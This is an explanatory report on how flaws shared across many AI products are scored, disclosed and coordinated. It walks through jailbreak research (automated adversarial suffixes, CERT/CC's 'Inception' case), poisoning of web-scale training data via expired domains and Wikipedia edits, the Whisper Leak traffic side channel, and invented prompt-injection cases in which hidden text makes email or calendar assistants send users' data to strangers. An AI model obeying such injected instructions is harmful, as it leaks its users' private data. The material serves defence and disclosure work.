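OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds deployment to a CVSS score. It is for agents with tools such as email or databases. The project announced version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score, and then gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. These include how freely it acts without human approval, how powerful its tools are, whether it remembers earlier sessions, and whether it works with other agents. If $F$ is the total, OWASP calculates the score as:

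$$\text{AIVSS} = \left[\text{CVSS} + (10 - \text{CVSS}) \times \frac{F}{10} \times T\right] \times M$$

$T$ is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 if there are no effective mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones.

In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee plants false material in a database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The base score is 5.8 and the factors add up to 7.5. The agent's abilities add 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.1, so the final score is 8.9. If the agent's powers were more limited and its factors added up to 2.5, the final score would be 6.8.

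This suits prompt injection, where the danger comes largely from what the model is allowed to do. OWASP advises deployers to restrict the agent rather than concentrate on a patch when the agent's abilities account for most of the score. That advice is just as useful when no patch exists. But the analyst has to know the agent's permissions, memory, identity and links to other agents, not just which language model it uses.

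The formula also leaves little room for the ten factors when the base score is high. Two agents with a base score of 9.5 can differ by at most half a point before mitigations, even if one can do almost nothing and the other runs a company's servers. In the first six worked examples, the base scores range from 5.8 to 9.4 but the final scores only from 8.9 to 10.0, partly because OWASP chose powerful agents with no mitigations. OWASP calls the base score a "baseline risk floor", yet strong mitigations would lower its tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, well below that example's base score of 9.4. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigations as provisional, and says analysts should compare severity bands, not decimals.

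AIVSS is of little use for the photo service, which has no tools or memory to score. OWASP is also drafting an SSVC tree for AI agents, for use alongside the scores. The tree seems the better place to start for a flaw in a method, because it doesn't require somebody to invent a base score first.

### What scanners can find

A deployer can't answer any of these questions about a system it doesn't know it has. For ordinary software, a scanner does much of the searching by matching installed versions to CVE records, but an adversarial weakness has no version to match. No register links products to training methods, and Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that proprietary products rarely reveal their model or algorithm. They expected some vendors to argue that the choice of algorithm was intellectual property, and thought the argument would be weaker where people have a strong right to an explanation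 of automated decisions. They expected that deployers would have to identify affected systems mostly by hand, by adding notes to their inventories. Without those notes, an identifier for an algorithm might have no practical effect, because no one would match it to a running system.

Secrecy matters less for gradient descent than this suggests. Almost every modern neural network is trained with some form of it, so a buyer who knows that a product contains a neural network can usually assume that gradient descent was used. A complete register of training methods would be very long and wouldn't help anyone decide where to start. The buyer would learn more by asking whether strangers can influence the classifier's inputs and what happens when it is wrong. SSVC also requires this information.

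Another way to find vulnerable systems is to attack them. CERT/CC recommends testing models against known attacks and names three free software libraries that implement them. A successful attack shows that a product is vulnerable, even if the vendor won't say how it trained the model. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since a better one might work. A company with hundreds of products would first need to know which of them contain a model.

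Companies often don't know this. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* reports on a 2026 study by Cobalt, a penetration testing company that clients hire to attack their systems and find weaknesses. Cobalt's survey of 455 security leaders and practitioners found that "shadow AI", meaning tools that employees use without approval, was behind 44% of confirmed AI security incidents. Joe Brinkley, Cobalt's head of offensive security research, says that ordinary inventories, which look for servers and network addresses, miss these tools. An employee who pastes company data into a browser extension appears to be browsing the web.

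Brinkley says that companies with mature security programmes look instead for traffic to AI services and for unapproved browser plugins. This could reveal an assistant that sends text to an outside language model, but not a classifier inside a security camera that never contacts an AI service. The camera's buyer would still depend on the manufacturer.

### What an AI bill of materials records

The manufacturer could supply this information in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. If forty document viewers share the faulty library that causes PageTurner's overflow and each has an SBOM, a hospital can search the lists for that library. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, sets out the minimum these lists should contain.

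A software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI product needs to list more than code libraries. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI SBOM, which add to the general SBOM elements. They cover the bill itself, models, datasets, infrastructure, security controls, system properties and performance metrics, according to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that the guidance is voluntary, so a vendor can leave out a training method it considers secret unless a customer or a law requires disclosure.

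GitHub's *Minimum Elements*, a developer's proposal, shows what part of an entry might look like. It matches elements from an earlier paper by Germany's cybersecurity agency to fields in CycloneDX, a common SBOM format. An entry for the photo service's classifier, with invented details, might contain the following.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Machine learning model |
| Name | LeafTag 4.2 |
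| Training technique | Supervised learning with stochastic gradient descent |
| Training data | 12 million licensed photographs |
| Documentation | Link to the dataset's datasheet |

A buyer who had read CERT/CC's advisory could tell from this entry that the advisory probably applied to LeafTag. But if the carmaker had used the same model, its entry would be identical, even though one use scores 10.0 and the other 3.1. The buyer would also need to know who can supply images, what the product does with the answers, and whether the developer used adversarial training. Much of this would fit in the G7's categories for system properties, security controls and performance. A figure for accuracy under a named attack would be more useful than just "Adversarial training: yes", because the protection depends on which changes to the images the developer trained against.

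AI SBOMs should work better for flaws in particular models. If the makers of the 300 assistants built on Larch 2 each list that model, their customers can see which products need version 2.1. The lists could also help a researcher find every detector that companies have retrained from one published model, but they wouldn't show which of those detectors the printed shirt fools.

For prompt injection, recording that a product contains a language model would be a good start. The deployer could then ask what untrusted text the model reads and what it can do without approval. But an SBOM describes the product as the vendor shipped it. A customer who later connects an assistant to their company's files makes prompt injection much more dangerous without changing any component on the list.

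### How many findings companies resolve

Even when a tester finds a serious weakness in a particular product, its owner often leaves it unfixed. In Cobalt's penetration tests of AI and language model applications, companies had resolved 38.4% of serious findings in 2026, according to Help Net Security. This was the lowest rate for any type of system by more than ten percentage points, although it had nearly doubled in a year. About one in three AI findings was high-risk, compared with about one in eight for other systems.

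Cobalt gives three reasons for the low rate. Few employees understand both security and AI, most AI projects are new and have immature security processes, and fixing a flaw in a model often depends on the model's vendor. The third reason is the closest to the problem of ownership. If the flaw is confined to one model, the application's developer may have to wait for a new version. If every language model has it, waiting will not help, and the developer has to change the application.

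The figure doesn't show how often companies resolve method-level flaws, because the tests also find ordinary ones, such as SQL injection or a broken login page. Suppose 500 of 1,000 serious findings are ordinary and companies resolve 350 of those, or 70%. An overall rate of 38.4% would then mean that they resolved only 34 of the 500 method-level findings, or about 7%. The overall rate would be the same if they resolved 38.4% of each kind. Cobalt also has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the tests and recommends that people, not just automated tools, test every AI application.

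Surveys of the companies themselves may be no more reliable. More than half of the security leaders in Cobalt's survey said they consistently met their deadlines for repairs, but only about one in seven of the people doing the work agreed. Repair speed also varies widely, with the fastest companies closing high-risk findings in about ten days and the slowest leaving them open for an average of 249.

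Companies may also count some findings as resolved when the attack still works. A developer who blocks only the tester's exact wording of a hidden instruction would pass a retest with the original email, even if a reworded instruction still worked.

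## Whom to notify and when to publish

Someone who finds a flaw that many AI products share has to decide which companies to tell and how long to wait before telling everyone else. In each of four such cases between 2023 and 2025, some of the affected companies or maintainers heard about the flaw before the public did, even though nobody owned the technique at fault.

### Jailbreaks that work on several chatbots

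A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) present a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. It produces strings of mostly meaningless text that often get a model to comply when added after a harmful request. They developed the strings on small models that anyone can download, then tried them on commercial chatbots. By trying several strings for each request, they got GPT-3.5 to comply with 86.6% of their 388 test requests, and GPT-4 and Claude 1 to comply with about half. Claude 2 was much more resistant.

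Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, but they didn't say how much notice they gave. They expected the examples in their paper to stop working as a result, but thought it unclear whether anyone could adequately address the underlying weakness. One of their tests suggests that blocking examples achieves little. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 had still refused, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

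The strings also worked on several free models. Meta could train a more resistant version of its Llama model, but it couldn't change the copies that people had already downloaded and built into products. Those people learned of the attack when everyone else did, unless Meta warned them.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handled a similar case. Its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covers two jailbreaks, each from a different reporter. One, which its reporter named "Inception", affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The other affected seven of the eight. Both worked with nearly identical wording on every product they affected, which CERT/CC took as evidence of a systemic weakness. It considered each jailbreak low severity on its own, but thought the number of products affected increased the risk.

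CERT/CC notified OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to respond, Meta had 38 and X had 17.

It is hard to tell what the companies did with that time. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks. But it printed a statement only from DeepSeek and recorded receiving none from the other six companies. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability", though it promised to keep improving its model's protection. CERT/CC listed DeepSeek as affected by Inception in one part of the note and as not affected in another. It also named Microsoft's Copilot as affected but did not include Microsoft in its list of notified vendors.

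A company that used one of these chatbots would therefore have had to test it to learn whether the jailbreaks still worked. CERT/CC's machine-readable version of the note contains no CVE identifier for a scanner to match. Three months earlier, CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) had described a jailbreak of a single product, so it was at least obvious which company had to respond.

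### Dataset maintainers as substitute owners

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data to make the model misbehave. Nobody owns the practice of training models on the open web, but particular people maintain the collections that developers use. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers could get their own pictures into ten popular collections.

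Some collections of training images are too large to distribute as files, or contain pictures that the maintainers have no right to copy. The maintainers therefore publish a list of web addresses, usually with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures. Some of the websites have since closed, and anyone who buys an expired domain name controls what later developers download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M collection, or about 40,000 pictures. Earlier research had found that 0.01% was enough for some attacks. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten collections in the study.

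Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which regularly publishes a copy of all its articles that developers use for training. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the copy includes any that is on the page when Wikipedia makes it. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from records of past edits that a well-timed attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. They thought a real attacker would probably manage less, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans vandals.

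Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten collections and researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia. The Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. Carlini and colleagues also offered fixes. Six of the ten collections now come with a cryptographic fingerprint of each picture, which is much harder to forge than an MD5 fingerprint. A developer can compare fingerprints and discard any picture that has changed since the maintainers first collected it. The researchers also added this check as an option in the most popular downloading tool, which made 75% of the requests they observed.

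The maintainers could act as substitute owners because each controlled a list that many developers relied on. Of the four disclosures, this one most resembled the repair of PageTurner, the document viewer with the buffer overflow. But its success depends on developers using the check. Two of the older collections already had fingerprints. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each, and only one per collection verified the fingerprints.

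The check can also discard many harmless pictures. One collection originally had 3.3 million pictures, of which 2.9 million were still online in 2023. Only 1.1 million of those matched their original fingerprints. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing, but a developer who used the check would have to throw them all away, losing 62% of the pictures still available. A fingerprint that still matches after small changes would keep more of them, but attackers know how to fool that kind.

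For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested holding each copy back for a day so that trusted editors could correct it. They estimated that waiting a day would catch 90% of malicious edits, while waiting five minutes would catch 50%. They had no such remedy for Common Crawl, a large general collection of web pages, because it has no trusted original to compare with and no editors to remove vandalism. The maintainers repaired particular collections, but training on web pages that strangers control is still risky.

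### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending them in small pieces as the model produces them. Encryption hides the words in each piece but not its size or when it arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) used these patterns to guess what people were asking about. This is a side-channel attack, which exploits information a system gives away through its behaviour instead of breaking the encryption. An internet provider or a government could do it just by watching network traffic.

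McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, tested 28 models by training classifiers to separate questions about one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, from unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, they projected that an attacker could identify a fifth of the conversations on that topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

The projection is less certain than it sounds, because McDonald and Bar Or had at most 11,716 unrelated questions per model. Suppose a government watches a million conversations, 100 of them about the topic, and correctly flags 20 of those. If the classifier also wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 10,000, the government would get about 100 false alarms, and only 17% of its flags would be right. A test with 11,716 questions could easily miss an error rate that low. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise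 a conservative interpretation. Still, a government willing to investigate 120 people to identify 20 would find the attack useful.

McDonald and Bar Or began telling providers about the attack in June 2025, and Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) made it public on 7 November, at least 130 days later. They reported notifying 28 providers, but the 28 models they tested came from only 11 hosts, so the number of companies may have been smaller. By publication, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had deployed protections. OpenAI's adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a reply to disguise the piece's length. Microsoft copied this, and Mistral did something similar.

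On a model that Microsoft hosts, this padding reduced the attack's overall score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. That may be right, since an attack can score over 90% and still be bad at finding rare conversations. In an earlier round of tests, the best attack on the same model without padding scored 93.4%, but McDonald and Bar Or projected that if an attacker used it to catch a tenth of the target conversations, only 2.3% of the flagged conversations would be on the topic. However, Microsoft was judging its own fix, and the attack improved with more training data.

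Some of this was already public. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had shown in *What Was Your Prompt?* that the sizes of the pieces reveal the lengths of the words in a reply. They found this leak at many vendors, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, responded with random padding, but McDonald and Bar Or credit their own disclosure for the padding at OpenAI and Microsoft. Evidently, publishing a weakness doesn't lead every vendor to adopt the same defence, even a simple one.

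### What a company can do without the others

Of the four flaws, Whisper Leak is the easiest for companies to mitigate independently, because each provider controls how it sends its own replies. Besides padding its replies, a provider can send them in larger pieces, as Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already did, probably for other reasons. In McDonald and Bar Or's simulations, grouping at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most models. A provider can also mix in dummy data, which doesn't slow down the reply but doubles or triples the traffic. None of these methods removes the risk entirely, but each protects a provider's users even if its competitors do nothing.

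Protecting the picture collections takes more cooperation. A maintainer has to publish the fingerprints, a downloading tool has to support them, and the model's developer has to turn on the check. This is a vertical supply chain, like the one in which forty programs share one faulty library, so it makes sense to tell the maintainers and the tool's developers first. A model developer who heard earlier could do little except stop using the collection.

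Each company can respond to a jailbreak immediately and on its own, but the protection may not last. If it blocks the reported string or trains its model to refuse similar requests, attackers can look for another wording. Companies may also be unwilling to accept the drawbacks of better defences. Zou and colleagues point out that developers almost never used the best defences for image classifiers, because these were slow, made the classifier less accurate and protected against only a narrow range of attacks.

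Early notice can be worthwhile even when nobody can repair the method, as long as the companies notified can do something useful with it. How much detail they need depends on what they can do. A chatbot provider needs only a clear description of Whisper Leak to start padding its replies, but it may need many examples of a jailbreak to train its model against more than one wording.

### Which companies accept reports

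The finder also needs an address to write to. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies that build AI products and found no public way to report a vulnerability, not even a security email address, at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-related vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies.

Companies that provide models did better than the sample as a whole. Only 8% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and 48% had a policy that mentioned AI. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no channel. If a finder had to warn 30 companies typical of the whole sample, about 11 would have no address for reports and only about five would have a policy that covered AI.

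Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies explicitly placed each type of flaw in or out of scope.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

These percentages cover only the companies whose policies mention the flaw. Of all 264 companies, ten (less than 4%) have policies that accept prompt injection, and four (about 1.5%) have policies that accept adversarial examples.

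A company whose policy doesn't mention a type of flaw may still accept reports of it. The policy of Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Another 49 companies didn't mention AI but accepted reports through outside platforms that had added categories for AI flaws. Only seven explicitly refused all reports about AI. The study covers policies up to August 2025, and companies were changing them quickly, so more may mention AI now.

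Eight of the companies that excluded certain flaws said that the reports showed no demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that the results were hard to reproduce. OpenAI argued that model safety problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. These reasons are likely to exclude method-level flaws in particular, since a single vendor can rarely repair them. Eight companies, including OpenAI, offered a separate channel for AI problems, but without a reward.

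How the finder describes a flaw can affect whether a disclosure policy covers it. When policies defined a flaw by the damage to an AI system, such as unauthorised access to data, they placed it in scope 91% of the time. Someone who finds that an email assistant will follow a stranger's instructions should therefore report that the stranger can steal the user's files, and mention prompt injection only as the means. One policy accepted reports only when a model's output changed a victim's account or data. An adversarial example against a model in a laboratory would not qualify, though the same weakness might cause serious harm in a product the finder has never seen.

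The report may also reach a company that can't change the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI applications either forward such reports to the model's provider or tell finders which model they use. Otherwise the finder would have to guess whom to notify. Even a company that receives the report may not act on it. They describe an earlier case in which researchers told several providers of commercial language models about an attack that used invisible characters, and most of the providers didn't fix it at the time.

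### Keeping a secret among many vendors

In multi-party disclosure, somebody has to track which vendors have the report, whether they accept it, and what publication date they have agreed to. Vultron, a protocol that Allen Householder of CERT/CC proposed in 2022, gives participants a common way to do this. It separates three things that people tend to mix up: how each participant is handling the report, whether an embargo is in force, and what has happened to the vulnerability.

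A participant might have received the report, judged it valid or invalid, accepted or deferred the work, or closed the case. An embargo might be proposed, active, under revision or over. Six yes-or-no questions describe the vulnerability: does the vendor know about it, is a fix ready, have people installed the fix, does the public know about the vulnerability, has someone published a way to exploit it, and are attackers exploiting it? Only 32 of the 64 combinations of answers are possible, because a vendor can't prepare a fix for something it doesn't know about, and nobody can install a fix that isn't ready. This leaves four combinations of the first three answers, each of which can go with any of the eight combinations of the other three.

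With the Inception jailbreak, the participants could have used such a record to see that on 20 March 2025 Meta knew about the flaw and X did not. The question about a fix would have been harder to answer. Blocking the reported wording is only a mitigation, so the case might never close unless the participants agreed on what counts as finished.

Vultron is more helpful for deciding when secrecy no longer makes sense. Its participants shouldn't begin an embargo, and should end an existing one, if the flaw or a way to exploit it is public or if attackers are using it. Researchers had been publishing adversarial examples for years before CERT/CC's advisory on gradient descent in 2020, so there was nothing left to embargo. But the protocol only organises participants whom somebody has already identified, and it can't supply a list of every company that uses a technique.

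A longer list would also make the secret harder to keep. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each party has a 5% chance of leaking and that the parties leak independently. If $n$ parties know and each has a probability $p$ of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each party notified has a 5% chance of leaking the vulnerability, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among 10 parties is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 14 parties it is just over half, and with 30 it is 79%. The 5% is invented, and real leaks are not independent, since a journalist who hears a rumour from one company may call the others. The risk also grows with time. If 5% is the risk over three months, 10 parties asked to keep the secret for six months have a 64% chance of a leak, the same as 20 parties over three months.

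A coordinator can reduce the risk of a leak by telling some parties later. Suppose ten companies that must develop a mitigation get 90 days' notice, and twenty that only need to install it get nine. If the risk is proportional to time, the twenty add only as much risk as two companies told at the start. The chance of a leak is 46%, instead of 79% if all thirty were told at the start. But the twenty have only nine days to prepare, and they may well be smaller companies that need longer. With a flaw in a method, they may also have to develop their own mitigations, which makes a late warning much less useful.

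### How long to wait when there will be no fix

PageTurner's embargo ended when the repaired version came out. When the flaw is in a method, waiting for a complete fix could keep the public uninformed indefinitely, so those who agree to an embargo need a different condition for ending it.

An embargo can still be worthwhile if companies use it to mitigate the flaw. Four companies added protections while Whisper Leak was secret, so their users were safer by the time attackers could read about it. But users could also have protected themselves if they had known about the flaw. Microsoft advises people worried about privacy not to discuss highly sensitive topics with a chatbot over an untrusted network, to use a virtual private network, or to choose a service that doesn't stream its replies. For more than four months, nobody outside the disclosure had this advice, including those who might have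 needed it most, such as someone asking a chatbot about a banned protest.

The best length for an embargo depends on how quickly companies can act. Suppose a researcher finds a hidden instruction that makes 12 companies' email assistants forward their users' files. Within four weeks, nine of the companies can require the user's approval for each transfer. A tenth needs 12 weeks, and the other two don't answer. Extending the embargo from four weeks to 12 would help the tenth company's users, but users of the two silent companies would go another eight weeks without knowing that they should disconnect their files. Four weeks is better unless the tenth company has many more users than the other two, or attackers are very unlikely to find the instruction themselves. The researcher should also announce the publication date at the start, because no single software release will end the embargo and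 a slow company could always ask for more time.

Ordinary software vendors usually get 45 to 90 days before publication, which they use mainly to write and test a patch. That period is a poor fit for a method with no owner to patch it, and it may no longer suit ordinary software very well either. The slowest companies in Cobalt's 2026 figures took far longer than 90 days to close high-risk findings. But those findings came from tests the companies had paid for, with no threat of publication, so a deadline might have made the companies faster.

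Attackers may also be more likely now to find a bug within 90 days. Participants in the CVE Program's 2026 forum said that AI tools have added to vendors' workload by finding more bugs, and attackers can probably use the same tools to find the same bugs. If an attacker had a 1% chance each day of finding a particular bug, for example, the chance would be 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90. Vendors with longer queues want more time just as secrecy is becoming less reliable. This is a good reason to doubt that 90 days should be the default, but the evidence is too indirect to show what should replace it.

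### Publishing at once, telling vendors first or holding something back

Researchers who study machine learning have often published attacks without telling any vendor. This is reasonable for much of their work. If someone trains an image classifier for research and finds a new way to mislead it, there may be no affected product. Publication also lets other researchers test whether defences work, and Nasr and colleagues found that many don't. A company that relied on one of those defences would want to know that it had failed.

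Immediate publication also treats companies equally. If a finder tells only a few large providers, everyone who has built a product on a free model learns of the flaw later. And vendors may waste the advance notice. CERT/CC told seven companies about the Inception case and had a statement from only one of them to print.

Zou and colleagues told vendors first but argued for publishing their research in full. They wrote that their techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared and that any determined team would have discovered them. Because people were already sharing handwritten jailbreaks, Zou and colleagues thought their release would add little harm at the time. Their results partly undercut this argument. In one test, their program got a model to produce an exact harmful sentence 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier program. The release therefore gave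 attackers a more effective program than they had before, though a person who wanted only one harmful answer could probably have got it with an existing jailbreak.

Telling vendors first means that some people will be safer when the attack becomes public, usually after a modest delay. After direct warnings about the picture collections and Whisper Leak, maintainers and providers made changes that they might otherwise have made later or not at all. Telling vendors first makes the most sense when the finding is a working attack on products whose makers the finder can reach. Those makers can do much less about a general result on how models learn. If a project produces both, the researchers could publish the general result at once and give the makers a few weeks before releasing the attack, as long as other people can't easily work out the attack from the result.

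Partial publication is a compromise in which the finder explains what the attack can do, which products it affects and how people can protect themselves, but withholds the material needed to carry it out. CERT/CC described the two 2025 jailbreaks in general terms without printing the prompts. Zou and colleagues left detailed dangerous instructions out of the chatbot answers they showed, but they released the program that finds the attack strings, so the omission didn't make it much harder to get such instructions from a chatbot.

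Withholding material helps most when it is hard to recreate. A reader might be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from a one-sentence description, so leaving out the exact wording gains little time. Without the researchers' code, an attacker repeating Whisper Leak would have to write new software, collect thousands of replies and train a classifier. Microsoft still published its trained models and data-collection code when it could name only four companies with protections. This made the attack easier to copy but also gave the other providers a way to test their services.

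Withholding evidence also makes a claim harder for outsiders to check. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that its model had made up the supposedly secret information in the report. CERT/CC didn't publish the example, so readers can't tell whether DeepSeek was right. A finder could reduce this problem by giving the withheld material to independent testers as well as the vendors, and by setting a date to publish it.

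## Proposed reporting systems and coordination centres

Someone who finds a flaw in a method can warn only the companies they know about, and those companies have little reason to warn their competitors. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed shared systems to pass such reports on. These systems could also do other jobs that Alder Software did for PageTurner, such as deciding whether a report is right and telling users about it. How much they help with a flaw in a method depends on what happens to a report when nobody can fix the problem.

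### Twelve ways to report a flaw

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these systems existed. The researchers were even less likely to have heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC, which are better known among software security experts.

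The systems differ greatly in how much a reporter has to fill in. The last row shows FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built in response.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (security flaws) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
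| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Someone reporting a flaw in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to the two companies, CERT/CC and CISA would have to fill in at least 40 fields, often with the same information. Many would probably stop after the first form. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

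### Judging a model by its own documentation

A reporter and a vendor may also disagree about whether a model has a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a process for settling such disputes. The process would feed a public list called Common Flaws and Exposures (CFE), a counterpart to CVE that would also cover problems outside security, such as bias.

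The proposal defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Each vendor would therefore have to state both in an extended model card, a document that describes the model. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform. For example, the maker of a malware detector might state that the detector misses no more than 10% of malicious programs. The scope covers the model's limits and known problems.

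Anyone could submit a report, even with a single example of an input and the wrong output. The vendor would check that the example was genuine and decide whether it contradicted the model card. If the vendor rejected the report, the reporter could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at evidence that the vendor didn't want the reporter to see. Software would store the examples from accepted reports and rerun them on later versions of the model, which could reveal that a defence had been lost.

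The process has to allow for models making mistakes. Suppose a reporter shows that the malware detector missed 20 of 100 malicious programs. If the reporter chose the 100 at random and the true miss rate was 10%, a result at least that bad would occur only about once in 500 tries, so the card is probably wrong. But if the reporter tested 1,000 programs and submitted 100 chosen to include 20 misses, the result is not evidence against the card. Cattell and colleagues think a report is much more valuable if it describes an easy, repeatable way to get past a filter. Attacks on a method are often easy and repeatable.

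However, the card also lets vendors exclude such attacks. According to Cattell and colleagues, the scope is mainly meant to rule out known problems that the vendor doesn't intend to fix, or can't fix, within a year. In one of their sample statements, a vendor admits that its image model is vulnerable to a type of adversarial example and warns against using it for sensitive applications. That warning would help buyers, but the vendor could reject any report of that type of attack, however much harm the attack did.

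Two parts of the proposal limit this. If the vendor sells the model inside a system that it claims will block adversarial examples, a successful attack is in scope. The panel can also consider common uses that the vendor never intended. Suppose a vendor warns against using its image model for security, but a third of its customers use it to unlock doors. The panel could bring that use into scope, suggest temporary mitigations, or decide that the flaw deserves public disclosure even though the card excludes it. Cattell and colleagues don't say how common a use must be, and the panel's decision wouldn't carry much weight unless the vendor had agreed to the process.

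Coordinated Flaw Disclosure also deals with one model card at a time. If 200 classifiers share a weakness, someone has to check it against 200 cards, and may find that it counts as a flaw in only 120 of them. This is partly reasonable, because a photo-tagging service and a car's vision system need different levels of protection. But if one company accepted a report, the other 199 would be alerted only through the CFE list.

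Cattell and colleagues planned a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues believe this showed that the approach was feasible. The trial tested the procedure better than it tested vendors' willingness to follow it, because it didn't include a company that was unwilling to work with the panel.

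### Following one report through FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI leaves the verdict to others and concentrates on getting a report to them. Suppose Mira, who found the bug in PageTurner, starts testing AI assistants. She discovers that a sentence hidden in a calendar invitation makes an assistant called Dayplan email its user's appointments to a stranger. The same sentence works on a competitor, Slate. Dayplan is one of the 300 assistants that use the Larch 2 language model, while Slate uses a model from a different company, Rowan. (All of these are invented.)

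Mira first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the third question would stop the submission and direct her to specialised authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Mira answers yes only to the second, so FLARE-AI treats her report as a vulnerability and shows her the fields that apply.

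She then gives her contact details, which are optional, and names the affected systems. Naming systems is awkward when a flaw is transferable. During the consultations, researchers were unsure whether to select every affected model or to indicate how common the flaw was across providers. Mira can name several systems or mark the system as unknown. She names the two models and the two assistants because she hasn't tested any others.

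Next she rates the harm to individuals and to society separately, since a leaked appointment might be minor for one person but serious across millions of users. She describes the attack, adds steps to reproduce it and gives her plans for publishing. At the eighth and last step she can either only download the report or choose who should receive it. If a report names a model that FLARE-AI recognises, the software adds the model's developer to the distribution list, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases. Mira sends the report to Larch, Rowan and CERT/CC.

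This part of the process assumes that the report names a product. If Mira had discovered a weakness in all classifiers trained a certain way, she could have marked the system as unknown and sent the report to CERT/CC, but FLARE-AI would have had no model from which to identify the developers to add.

The report may also not reach the companies best able to help. Larch can train its model to ignore Mira's sentence, but only the assistants' makers can require a user's approval before an assistant sends anything. Dayplan's maker will hear about the flaw if Larch or CERT/CC passes on the report, or if Mira finds the company's contact address herself. The makers of the other 299 assistants depend on Larch or CERT/CC to tell them. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, for instance from a model to the products that use it.

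### From CERT/CC to the vendors

At CERT/CC, the report enters VINCE, the centre's case management platform. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team then review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the team, says that a reporter may spot a problem in one system without checking whether other vendors' products share the same structural weakness, but her team can look across vendors.

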